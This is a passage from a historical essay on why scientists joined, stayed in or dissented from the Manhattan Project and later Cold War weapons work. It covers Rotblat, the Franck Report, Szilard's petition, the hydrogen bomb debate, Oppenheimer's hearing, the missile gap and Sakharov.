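By then Groves had also sent the Alsos mission to Europe to follow the advancing armies and question scientists. In Italy, two physicists told the team that a German bomb would take at least ten years. In Paris, in the late summer of 1944, Joliot said that the Germans had made little progress, though some of his questioners did not fully trust him. The mission reached Strasbourg in November. Its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that the Germans had no atomic bomb and were unlikely to get one "in a reasonable time" (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear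 Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*). In his report of 8 December, he remarked that the Germans had not bothered to keep most of the work secret.

### Was it right to start?

The belief that Germany had a bomb project was false from 1942 at the latest. Before that it was partly true, since Germany had a secret uranium programme, which it started in 1939, before the Americans started theirs. But the two countries were unknowingly competing to understand how a reactor works, and only the United States ever set out to build a bomb.

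Whether the project was a mistake depends partly on what would have happened without it. Critics argue that the race was an illusion and that its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world early, perhaps by a decade. In peacetime, the United States would hardly have spent 0.4 per cent of its national income in a single year on an unproven weapon. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, by the usual estimate a year or two sooner than it could have without spies inside the American project. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, the powers might have found it easier to agree on controls.

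The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Soviet leaders expanded their programme when they learned of the Allied ones, and again after Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work. The decade is a guess, however. Fission was public knowledge, two physicists had worked out the principle of the bomb in a few days, and Britain was working on it before the United States took much interest. Nobody can say how long the great powers would have waited to build such a weapon, or whether they would have handled it more wisely in 1955.

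Defenders of the project say that the scientists had to decide without knowing any of this, and against Hitler. Rabi's reply to Fermi contains most of their case. They argue that if there was even a one in ten chance that only the Nazis would have atomic bombs, waiting for proof would have been reckless. The project cost about as much as nine days of American war spending, which was little compared with the possible loss. Jervis thought the security dilemma was most severe in this situation, when a state that holds back may lose everything if it guesses wrong.

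Fear of a German bomb was an incomplete argument for building an American one, because an American bomb could have prevented a German attack only by threatening retaliation, and nobody knows whether that would have deterred Hitler. The Allies could also attack the German programme directly, as Norwegian saboteurs did when they blew up equipment at the heavy-water plant. But sabotage could fail, and it worked only against sites the Allies knew about. Starting the project was reasonable given what physicists could find out between 1939 and 1942.

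Nobody put nearly as much effort into rechecking the belief that they were in a race with Germany as into acting on it. Large-scale spending began in the autumn of 1942, a few months after Speer had turned the bomb down, and Groves took charge of intelligence only the following summer. A serious effort to learn about the German programme would have cost very little compared with a single plant at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the Americans separated uranium. Preston (2017) describes the sources as fragments that analysts had to piece together, so the effort might not have produced certainty, but it would have given the scientists something better to go on than their own fears.

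Half of the project's spending through August 1945 came in 1944, most of it before Goudsmit read the papers at Strasbourg. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos around the end of that year because there was no German bomb to deter. Groves wanted more proof. In April 1945 his men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore in a salt mine near Stassfurt, and he told the army's chief of staff that while the ore was missing they could not have ruled out that Germany was preparing to use atomic weapons. Germany would have needed much more than ore to build a bomb, and Goudsmit had found neither a uranium separation plant nor a working reactor. By Groves's standard, the German threat could end only when the Allies had occupied Germany and accounted for its uranium, which they did a few weeks before it surrendered.

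## Why did so few physicists leave when Germany was no longer a threat?

Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany was not going to have an atomic bomb. He was a Polish physicist who had come to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick. He saw early on that a uranium bomb might be possible and hated the idea, but after Hitler overran Poland, he decided that Britain would need one to deter a German bomb. That remained his only reason for doing the work.

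Rotblat did not publish his story until 1985, in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (the core is available as *Rotblat Account*). In March 1944 he was living with the Chadwicks at Los Alamos when General Groves came to dinner and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally. Niels Bohr told him to expect a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat could also see how much effort the bomb required of the Americans, and he doubted that Germany could match it while losing a war.

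In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), Rotblat said he decided to leave Los Alamos in October 1944, when Chadwick told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. After Chadwick passed on his request to leave, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file alleging that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. Because the agents had recorded dates and places, he could prove that they had invented much of the rest. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom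 he had left behind in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve.

Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Rotblat was also pushed to leave. Rotblat had refused to take British citizenship. In December 1944 the British and Americans were quarrelling over French scientists on the project who wanted to go home and see Joliot, by then a known Communist, and Chadwick could simplify his own position by having only British subjects on his team. But if Rotblat remembered the date correctly, he had asked to leave before that quarrel began, so the quarrel can only have made Chadwick more willing to agree. Groves's remark may not have been decisive either. Stan Norris, who has written a book on Groves, pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Rotblat stayed another eight months after hearing it. Brown (2025),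 in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the departure far more complicated than Rotblat's 1985 essay suggests, "but no less noble".

### What the others knew, and why they stayed

Few of Rotblat's colleagues had his information. Chadwick saw secret intelligence and shared some of it with him, whereas Groves, according to Norris, tried to limit news of the Alsos findings so that the scientists would keep working. Seven members of the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe. For most of the physicists, then, the German threat ended in May 1945. They still had about ten weeks to resign before the first test, but nobody is known to have done so.

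Rotblat could not ask his colleagues why they stayed once he had announced that he was leaving, so he relied on earlier conversations and much later ones. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off their objections until peacetime. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

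The war with Japan was the best of these reasons. Japan had attacked the United States, and American commanders were planning a November invasion in which they expected very heavy losses. But the physicists had joined to deter a German bomb, and they knew that Japan lacked the resources to make one. Continuing for the sake of the Pacific war meant preparing a first strike on a country that could not retaliate with a bomb of its own. A scientist might have defended that too, but would have needed a different argument from the one about deterring Germany.

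The physicists' superiors had thought about Japan much earlier. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target*, describes a meeting on 5 May 1943 of the project's Military Policy Committee, whose members favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet in the Pacific. They reasoned that if it failed to explode, the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, was amazed when Makhijani told him this in 1995. This was a single speculative discussion, not a settled plan, and Makhijani calls the evidence fragmentary. But he found no plans for using the bomb on Germany, even though the German threat had brought most of the physicists into the project.

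Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave a different account of why people stayed. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalls that he first refused to join and went back to his thesis. After about three minutes he began to pace the floor, thinking about Hitler with an atomic bomb, and he went to the project's meeting that afternoon. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that when the BBC asked him towards the end of his life how he felt about having taken part, he answered ruefully that in the race against the clock he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

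Rotblat's explanations assume that his colleagues considered leaving and found reasons to stay. Feynman's answer suggests that he never considered it. Word and Silence's *week of the bomb wednesday* (2019), a collection of quotations from participants, quotes Victor Weisskopf as saying that the thought of quitting "did not even cross my mind". Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group at Los Alamos, could not understand afterwards why he had not left when Germany was defeated, since leaving would have been consistent with everything he believed in. He said that it "simply was not in the air". These are memories from decades later, and it is easier to admit to not having thought about leaving than to having stayed out of ambition. But they fit the way the physicists worked. Each had to make a hard decision to join, but the daily problem-solving that followed never required him to decide again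 whether to stay.

On 27 March 1945, Groves and the under secretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead with the project. By then the government had spent an enormous sum on it, and James Byrnes, a senior adviser to Roosevelt, had warned the president that Congress would investigate relentlessly if it failed.

### How secrecy kept doubters apart

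Wilson also said that he did not know of anyone who had left, though he allowed that someone might have. Rotblat had worked in Wilson's own group. The order to keep quiet had worked so well that Wilson did not know Rotblat had left for the reason that later troubled Wilson himself.

The physicists at Los Alamos knew what they were making, despite compartmentalisation. They held weekly meetings on the technical work, and some met in the evenings to talk about politics. Rotblat remembered twenty or more people discussing whether to divide Germany after the war, but said they tended to avoid talking about the bomb. He thought he might have told one colleague what Groves had said at dinner.

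Wilson did once raise the subject openly. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, he describes putting up notices early in 1945 for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held the meeting anyway, and about twenty people discussed why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. He said that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and the group agreed that the delegates should know about atomic weapons when they planned the peace. Many of the scientists also suspected that the army would keep an untested bomb secret after the war. So the group decided that it should finish the bomb and demonstrate it for the sake of peace.

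This was a serious argument, but it depended on testing the bomb before delegates signed the United Nations Charter. Work on the bomb continued after they signed it on 26 June 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July.

In Chicago the army ordered scientists to meet only in twos and threes. John Simpson, a young physicist, recalled that he and his friends did not know that senior colleagues were discussing the same worries. Wilson carried technical news between the two laboratories and heard some of the Chicago talk about a demonstration, but never learned that scientists there had sent the government a formal proposal. A doubter in either place could easily think that hardly anyone agreed with him, and he had no safe way to find out.

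### Bohr's approaches and the Franck Report

Bohr tried to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, as a first step towards international control. Churchill kept him waiting for five weeks and then gave him half an hour on 16 May 1944. johnw, in *the thinkability of nuclear weapons 2b7*, quotes Bohr's son Aage, who remembered Churchill lecturing them "like schoolboys". Roosevelt talked to Bohr for an hour and a half on 26 August and seemed attracted to his ideas. In September the two leaders signed a note at Hyde Park, New York, rejecting his proposals. Einstein then suggested that he and Bohr write directly to leading scientists in other countries. Bohr refused, because he thought they should respect wartime secrecy.

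Szilard was also unsuccessful. He wanted to warn Roosevelt that atomic bombs could one day threaten American cities, and Einstein wrote a letter to get him an appointment, but Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945 without opening it. Truman's staff sent Szilard to Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought the Russians would be "more manageable" if the United States had the bomb.

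On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic energy, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago project, told his staff about the committee the next day, though Byers thinks he did not tell them what it had recommended. Several groups of scientists immediately began drafting advice. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate who had served with Haber's gas troops in the First World War, led the best-known group. Szilard was a member, and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the group's report.

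The Franck Report based its case mainly on American security. It said secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts of fission. A larger stock of bombs would not make the country safe either, since a weaker enemy would be tempted to strike first. Only an international agreement could help, but an unannounced attack on Japan would make other countries unwilling to trust the American government. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, the United States might still use the bomb with international approval.

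Franck and colleagues also argued that if no agreement could prevent an arms race, the United States should delay revealing the bomb and use the time to lengthen its lead. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the report.

Army censors blacked out a sentence about reputation before the Franck Report was published in 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found an original copy and deciphered the sentence, with some doubt about one word. In it, the scientists feared that early use of the bomb without warning would lead other nations "to regard us as a nascent Germany".

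Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note wrongly complaining that the report did not consider the lives the bomb would save, although the report says that the harm to international trust might outweigh the saving of American lives. Nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Rabinowitch later said it had felt as if "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded them.

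### The Scientific Panel's answer

The physicists Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised the Interim Committee as its Scientific Panel. In their reply, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945*, they recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. They acknowledged that their colleagues were divided, and that some wanted a purely technical demonstration. But they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

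The panel may well have been right that a demonstration on an empty island would fail, since Japan did not surrender immediately even after Hiroshima. But a failed demonstration would not have ruled out a later attack, and the invasion was still more than four months away. The panel did not explain why a demonstration was not worth trying. Historians still disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered before November without the bomb.

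At the end of their reply, the four said they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. That is a strange thing to add to a recommendation for bombing, since it might have been a reason to report the arguments of both sides without recommending anything.

Compton had thus sent his own staff's report to Stimson with a rebuttal attached, and then helped write the official answer to it. He did not think he was putting his country above everyone else. In his memoirs he praised Groves as a model patriot for saying that the welfare of mankind came first, but that no agency could serve it better than the United States. Bergson had reasoned in much the same way about France in 1914. Anyone who believes this will rarely see a conflict between loyalty to their country and loyalty to mankind.

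### The petition and the poll

In July 1945 Szilard asked his fellow scientists to sign a petition. His first draft opposed using the bomb at all, and in a cover letter of 4 July he reminded colleagues that people blamed the Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes. He then softened the text. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, has 70 names including his own and is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had still refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding.

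Another 67 people signed a version at Oak Ridge before the military stopped it there, saying it revealed that a usable bomb existed. Edward Teller meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos but first asked Oppenheimer. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Teller recalls Oppenheimer saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics and knew too little about it. A month earlier, Oppenheimer had signed the panel's advice to use the bomb.

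Groves had insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until 1 August, a week after the order to use the bomb had gone out. Truman was still in Europe, and an assistant in Stimson's office filed the petition as secret. Truman never saw it, though the Scientific Panel had told his advisers in June that the scientists were divided.

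Compton also had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago staff. Each voter chose one of five options and submitted its number in an envelope. Daniels's *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945) reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring about a quick surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
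| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option is ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over empty ground or an attack on a naval base, and someone who voted for it might even have thought that Hiroshima qualified. People have therefore added up the same votes in opposite ways. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* complains that someone presented the result as 87 per cent in favour of military use, a figure that combines the first three options. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*,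 says that over 80 per cent wanted a demonstration, which combines the second, third and fourth. The safest reading is that 127 of the 150 rejected the first option, and that most of these wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before the full use of the bomb.

This counts against Rotblat's belief that most scientists, at least in Chicago, were happy to leave such decisions to others. They gave their opinions when asked in private, but signing a petition was riskier. Groves was already looking for evidence against Szilard, and someone later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials used these lists to punish the signers. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, some because they could not get security clearance and others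 because they did not want to.

### Why Chicago dissented more than Los Alamos

By 1945 the Chicago scientists had largely finished their main task, which was to prove that a chain reaction would work and show how to produce plutonium. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) attributes their second thoughts to having time to think about the postwar world while their colleagues at Los Alamos were hurrying to assemble the bombs. Their background explains less, because Bethe, Teller and Weisskopf at Los Alamos were refugees from Europe, just as Szilard and Franck were.

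Leadership also mattered. Chicago had Szilard, who had been organising his colleagues since 1939, and a Nobel laureate willing to put his name to a report. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer attended the one known meeting on the subject and steered it towards finishing the bomb, and later talked Teller out of circulating the petition. As a result, nobody knows how many people there would have signed. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but believed the military had made its decision long before.

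The Los Alamos scientists began to organise once their work was done. In October 1945 Oppenheimer said that all they thought about now was the social and economic implications of the bomb. By then they had more time, and they knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

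## How did the Cold War keep scientists and philosophers working for their governments?

When physicists left Los Alamos and the other wartime laboratories for their universities, the armed forces offered to keep paying them. According to a history reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, the military assured scientists that they could keep their staff, avoid weapons work and devote themselves to theory. By the end of 1946 the services had spent many millions of dollars on research, some of it in university laboratories. Philip Morrison, a physicist who had helped assemble the bomb, warned a forum in New York that October that the easy terms would not last. He expected that the military, having gradually bought up science, would start to require particular weapons in its contracts.

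### Military money and American physics

The historian Paul Forman calculated in 1987 that 96 per cent of the money for academic physics research came from the military in 1949, and 98 per cent in 1954 (cited in Kaiser, 2020, *Physics in the 20th Century*). His military total included the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that took over the bomb laboratories from the army in 1947 but also paid for research with no obvious use in war. Even so, a university physicist in 1954 could hardly do research that needed funding without taking defence money. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, wrote that a high proportion of American physicists' working hours over the previous fifteen years had some connection with national security.

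Forman argued that military funding changed what physicists studied as well as how much research they did. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser. Charles Townes of Columbia University built the first maser, a device that amplifies microwaves, in a laboratory that the army, navy and air force jointly supported. He chaired a navy committee on very short radio waves, and the idea came to him on the morning of one of its meetings in 1951. Physics Today recounts that the Office of Naval Research later asked him to organise a conference on the technological uses of effects like those behind the maser. Forman concluded that physicists had turned from understanding nature towards making devices, while telling themselves that they still chose their own problems.

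Another historian, Daniel Kevles, objected in 1990 that this assumes the military diverted physics from a natural course. Nobody can say what that course would have been. Physicists also helped decide how the money was spent, and some of it went to particle physics that had no military use.

Townes's story partly supports both historians. Two senior colleagues told him that the maser would not work and that he was wasting money, but he continued, and no officer stopped him. But he was on the navy committee because the navy wanted shorter waves, and an equally gifted physicist in a field the services had no interest in would have had a smaller laboratory. An agency that chooses which proposals to fund can shift a whole field without having to give anyone an order or ask what the physicists think of the Soviet Union.

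### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

Weapons advisers, by contrast, needed a security clearance, which the government could take away. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee, which had nine members, all scientists and engineers. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and others called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fused, releasing far more energy. The AEC asked the committee for advice, and eight of its members met on 29 and 30 October.

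The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Its members saw no limit to the size of the explosion except the difficulty of delivering the bomb. All eight opposed an all-out effort to develop it. In the same report, they recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and looked for ways to make more uranium and plutonium, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general.

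Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians ever used it, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately that the weapon was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the Americans could probably detect a test even without inspectors.

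The commissioners disagreed, and they told President Truman in a report printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* that they could not settle the question. On 31 January 1950, Truman met three advisers for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, they said yes, and he replied that the United States had no choice. His public statement, in the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), committed the country to continuing the work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. NonPro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023) describes a letter of the same day in which he asked the AEC's chairman for no further official comment. Americans learned of the decision but could not read the committee's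 arguments, which the government kept secret until 1974.

Oppenheimer stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb after 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that the Soviets would inevitably make one. He later said the new design was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about it.

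This did not protect Oppenheimer. In December 1953 the AEC suspended his clearance, and its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent him a list of charges. Nichols had handled Szilard's petition in 1945. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before the war, and a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in the spring of 1954, he testified that the committee had not meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. The AEC's lawyer then asked whether he had signed a statement that a super bomb should never be produced. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he admitted that he had, and that the statement opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Teller testified that he would feel safer if public matters were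 in other hands.

The three-man board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The AEC upheld the decision by four votes to one, but its majority relied on his associations and lack of candour, not on his advice about the hydrogen bomb. The dissenter was Henry Smyth, the physicist who had written the official account of the wartime project.

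Freeman Dyson, a physicist who knew both men, thought the real issue was whether security rules should apply equally to the famous and the unknown. *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes his argument that an unknown person who had lied about possible spying would certainly have lost his clearance. This is a fair point about the lie, but the AEC had already reviewed Oppenheimer's file in 1947 and cleared him. Since then he had advised on the hydrogen bomb, and Lewis Strauss, who disagreed with his advice, had become the AEC's chairman. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision against Oppenheimer. Engelsberg Ideas' *Sakharov and Oppenheimer* quotes the statement that later evidence had only further affirmed his loyalty.

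Physicists kept working for the government after the hearing. Rabi and Hans Bethe both testified for Oppenheimer and went on advising. But every adviser now knew that an opinion he gave in confidence could be used as evidence against him years later, and nobody knows how many opinions people kept to themselves as a result. Most physicists took Oppenheimer's side, and many punished Teller by shunning him for the rest of his life.

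### RAND and the missile gap

The air force set up the RAND Corporation after the war to study its problems, and by the late 1950s many RAND researchers were working on how to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Daniel Ellsberg, a 27-year-old economist, came to RAND the following summer. By his account in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), air force and CIA forecasters expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps by 1959 if it made a crash effort. American retaliation depended on bombers at a limited number of bases. Several hundred missiles could destroy most of the bombers on the ground, and Soviet leaders could then attack, or threaten to, with little fear of retaliation.

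John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won, and some estimates of the Soviet missile force were still very high in 1961. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the official CIA figure that year was well over 100, and that he heard in August that the head of Strategic Air Command believed there were 1,000. According to The American Prospect (1994), analysts studying pictures from satellites that the United States had begun launching a year earlier concluded later in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles in place, all on low alert. The United States had about forty. In the declassified September estimate, the analysts allowed for 10 to 25 launchers, but the United States was ahead on either figure.

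Ellsberg thought his colleagues at RAND were as clever a group as he had ever met, and they were willing to argue. When he first offered an opinion, the strategist Herman Kahn told him that he was absolutely wrong, and Ellsberg felt at home. He worked seventy-hour weeks that summer, reading secret studies late into the night. He and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to draw on it. The researchers believed they understood the danger better than the generals or the president did. When an academic adviser accused him of selling out for a high salary, Ellsberg replied that he would have done the work for nothing.

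People at RAND argued much more about what to do if the forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were right than about whether they were right. Army and navy intelligence expected far fewer missiles, but Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* notes that officials sidelined them. Those services were easy to suspect of wanting money for their own weapons, but so was the air force, which wanted bombers and missiles and funded RAND. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made lower and more accurate forecasts because they started from different assumptions. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also helped mislead the Americans by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

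Secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. A RAND analyst could not show the forecasts to an outside critic, and few people had clearance to see the satellite results. In 1968 Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to become national security adviser, that a person with many special clearances soon stops learning from anyone without them, because he keeps thinking they would speak differently if they knew what he knows.

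The new missile figures gave Ellsberg reason to doubt that Khrushchev was bent on world conquest. Khrushchev had passed up a crash effort to build missiles in the only years when it might have let him disarm the United States. Ellsberg came to regard his part in the affair as the greatest mistake of his life.

The *Bulletin* article blames the false alarm for hastening the arrival of intercontinental missiles. It probably did, but it was not the only cause. President Eisenhower had given American missiles top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, long after its leaders knew that the missile gap had never existed. By then the programme had supporters in the air force, Congress and industry whose support did not depend on the forecast being true.

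### Sakharov and a rival that really was racing

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was sure that his country needed it. He had turned down weapons work in 1946 and 1947 because he did not want to leave fundamental physics or his teacher, Igor Tamm. In June 1948 the authorities put him in a group under Tamm to study the hydrogen bomb. "Nobody bothered to ask my consent", he wrote, as quoted in sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*. Within two months he had thought of a new design, the "layer cake". That autumn he refused to join the Communist Party and told a security police general that he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people. From 1950 he lived in comfortable housing at a secret weapons centre, where columns of prisoners from the labour camp next door passed his windows every morning, followed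 by guard dogs.

In memoirs quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, Sakharov wrote that he had no real choice about joining the weapons work, but that the energy he brought to it was his own. He enjoyed the physics, but he gave more weight to an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable". In the institute's *The Hydrogen Bomb*, he recalls feeling like a soldier in a scientific war. He thought the Soviet Union had to be able to deter the United States, and that the world was safer with two nuclear powers than with one.

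Soviet physicists had grounds for the first belief, since the United States had already used atomic bombs on two cities. The second is harder to judge. Late in life, Sakharov thought the balance of terror might have helped to prevent a third world war but was "not at all sure". He also came to think he had deceived himself, creating "an illusory world" to justify the cause because he had given so much to it. He called his position in those years practically a mirror image of Teller's, with the countries swapped. The biologist Max Perutz complains in *Patriotic Work* (London Review of Books) that Sakharov never asked whether it was wise to give such weapons to Khrushchev and Brezhnev, even after he understood what their regimes were like.

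Others did the work without believing in it. Stalin's police had jailed the theoretical physicist Lev Landau in 1938. He later did calculations for the Soviet bomb, but stopped after Stalin died, telling a colleague that he was no longer afraid. In 1957 the security police recorded him calling the Soviet regime fascist.

Sakharov thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. In 1989 he wrote that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the nuclear project, already knew what the new weapon could do and would not have given it up. They would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of "stupidity or weakness", and pressed on either way. He also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's idea of an agreement, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990).

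The documents support much of this. Soviet theorists started work on a hydrogen bomb in 1946 and did more from 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs sent an account of American ideas. This was more than a year before Truman's decision, but they were still a small group. David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that physicists recommended going ahead with the weapon in the summer of 1949. By his account, Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test and did nothing until he learned of Truman's announcement. He then asked at once for draft decrees, which Stalin signed before the end of February 1950. Beria explained in his covering letter that the enemy was going to have a very powerful new weapon, so the Soviet Union needed it as well.

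The Soviet leaders therefore had their own reasons for racing and were also reacting to the Americans. Stalin would probably have built a hydrogen bomb whatever Truman did, but Truman's public announcement seems to have made the large-scale Soviet effort start sooner. In a secret assessment in May 1952, Bethe warned of a similar effect, that a publicly intensified American programme would push the Russians to work harder. He also guessed that if they were following the American ideas of 1946, they were wasting their time. One Soviet team was following those ideas, and according to Gorelik it did not abandon the design until the end of 1953, almost four years after the Americans. Gorelik nevertheless thinks that Teller judged Soviet intentions better than most of his colleagues did.

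Holding back might have been safe even if the rival had carried on. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, considered what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice in 1950 and the Soviet Union had continued its work. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tested its first true superbomb in November 1955, as it did in reality. A smaller Soviet test in August 1953 would have alarmed the United States into starting a crash programme, which York expected to succeed between September 1955 and April 1956. In the meantime, the United States would have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, and a 500-kiloton fission bomb about as powerful as the Soviet device of 1953. A few months' difference in the first test would not have mattered much, because building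 a usable stockpile takes years.

York thought it more likely that the Soviet superbomb would have come later, because the American test of November 1952 had shown Soviet physicists that a better design existed. Holloway corrects him about which test mattered. Documents that came out after York wrote suggest that Soviet leaders did not know how powerful the 1952 test was, or even whether it was thermonuclear. They seem to have reacted to the American tests of 1954 instead. The later date does not change York's conclusion, since those tests would not have taken place either.

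This case counts against the argument, drawn from the Nazi bomb and the missile gap, that technological races are usually illusions. The Soviet Union was a real rival with good physicists, and it would very probably have ignored an American example of restraint. Truman's advisers were right that the Russians could build the bomb. But this did not prove that the United States had to build it too, because the committee had assumed the same thing and explained why the country would still be safe.

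### Philosophers and logicians

Weapons work also gave Soviet physicists some protection from philosophers. In June 1952 Alexander Maximov, a Marxist philosopher, attacked "Reactionary Einsteinism" in a navy newspaper, and physicists feared a purge like the one that had ruined Soviet genetics. That December eleven of them, including Landau, Tamm and Sakharov, wrote to Beria that relativity and quantum theory were the basis of atomic technology. The purge never came. The geneticists could not have defended themselves the same way, because the bomb did not depend on their work.

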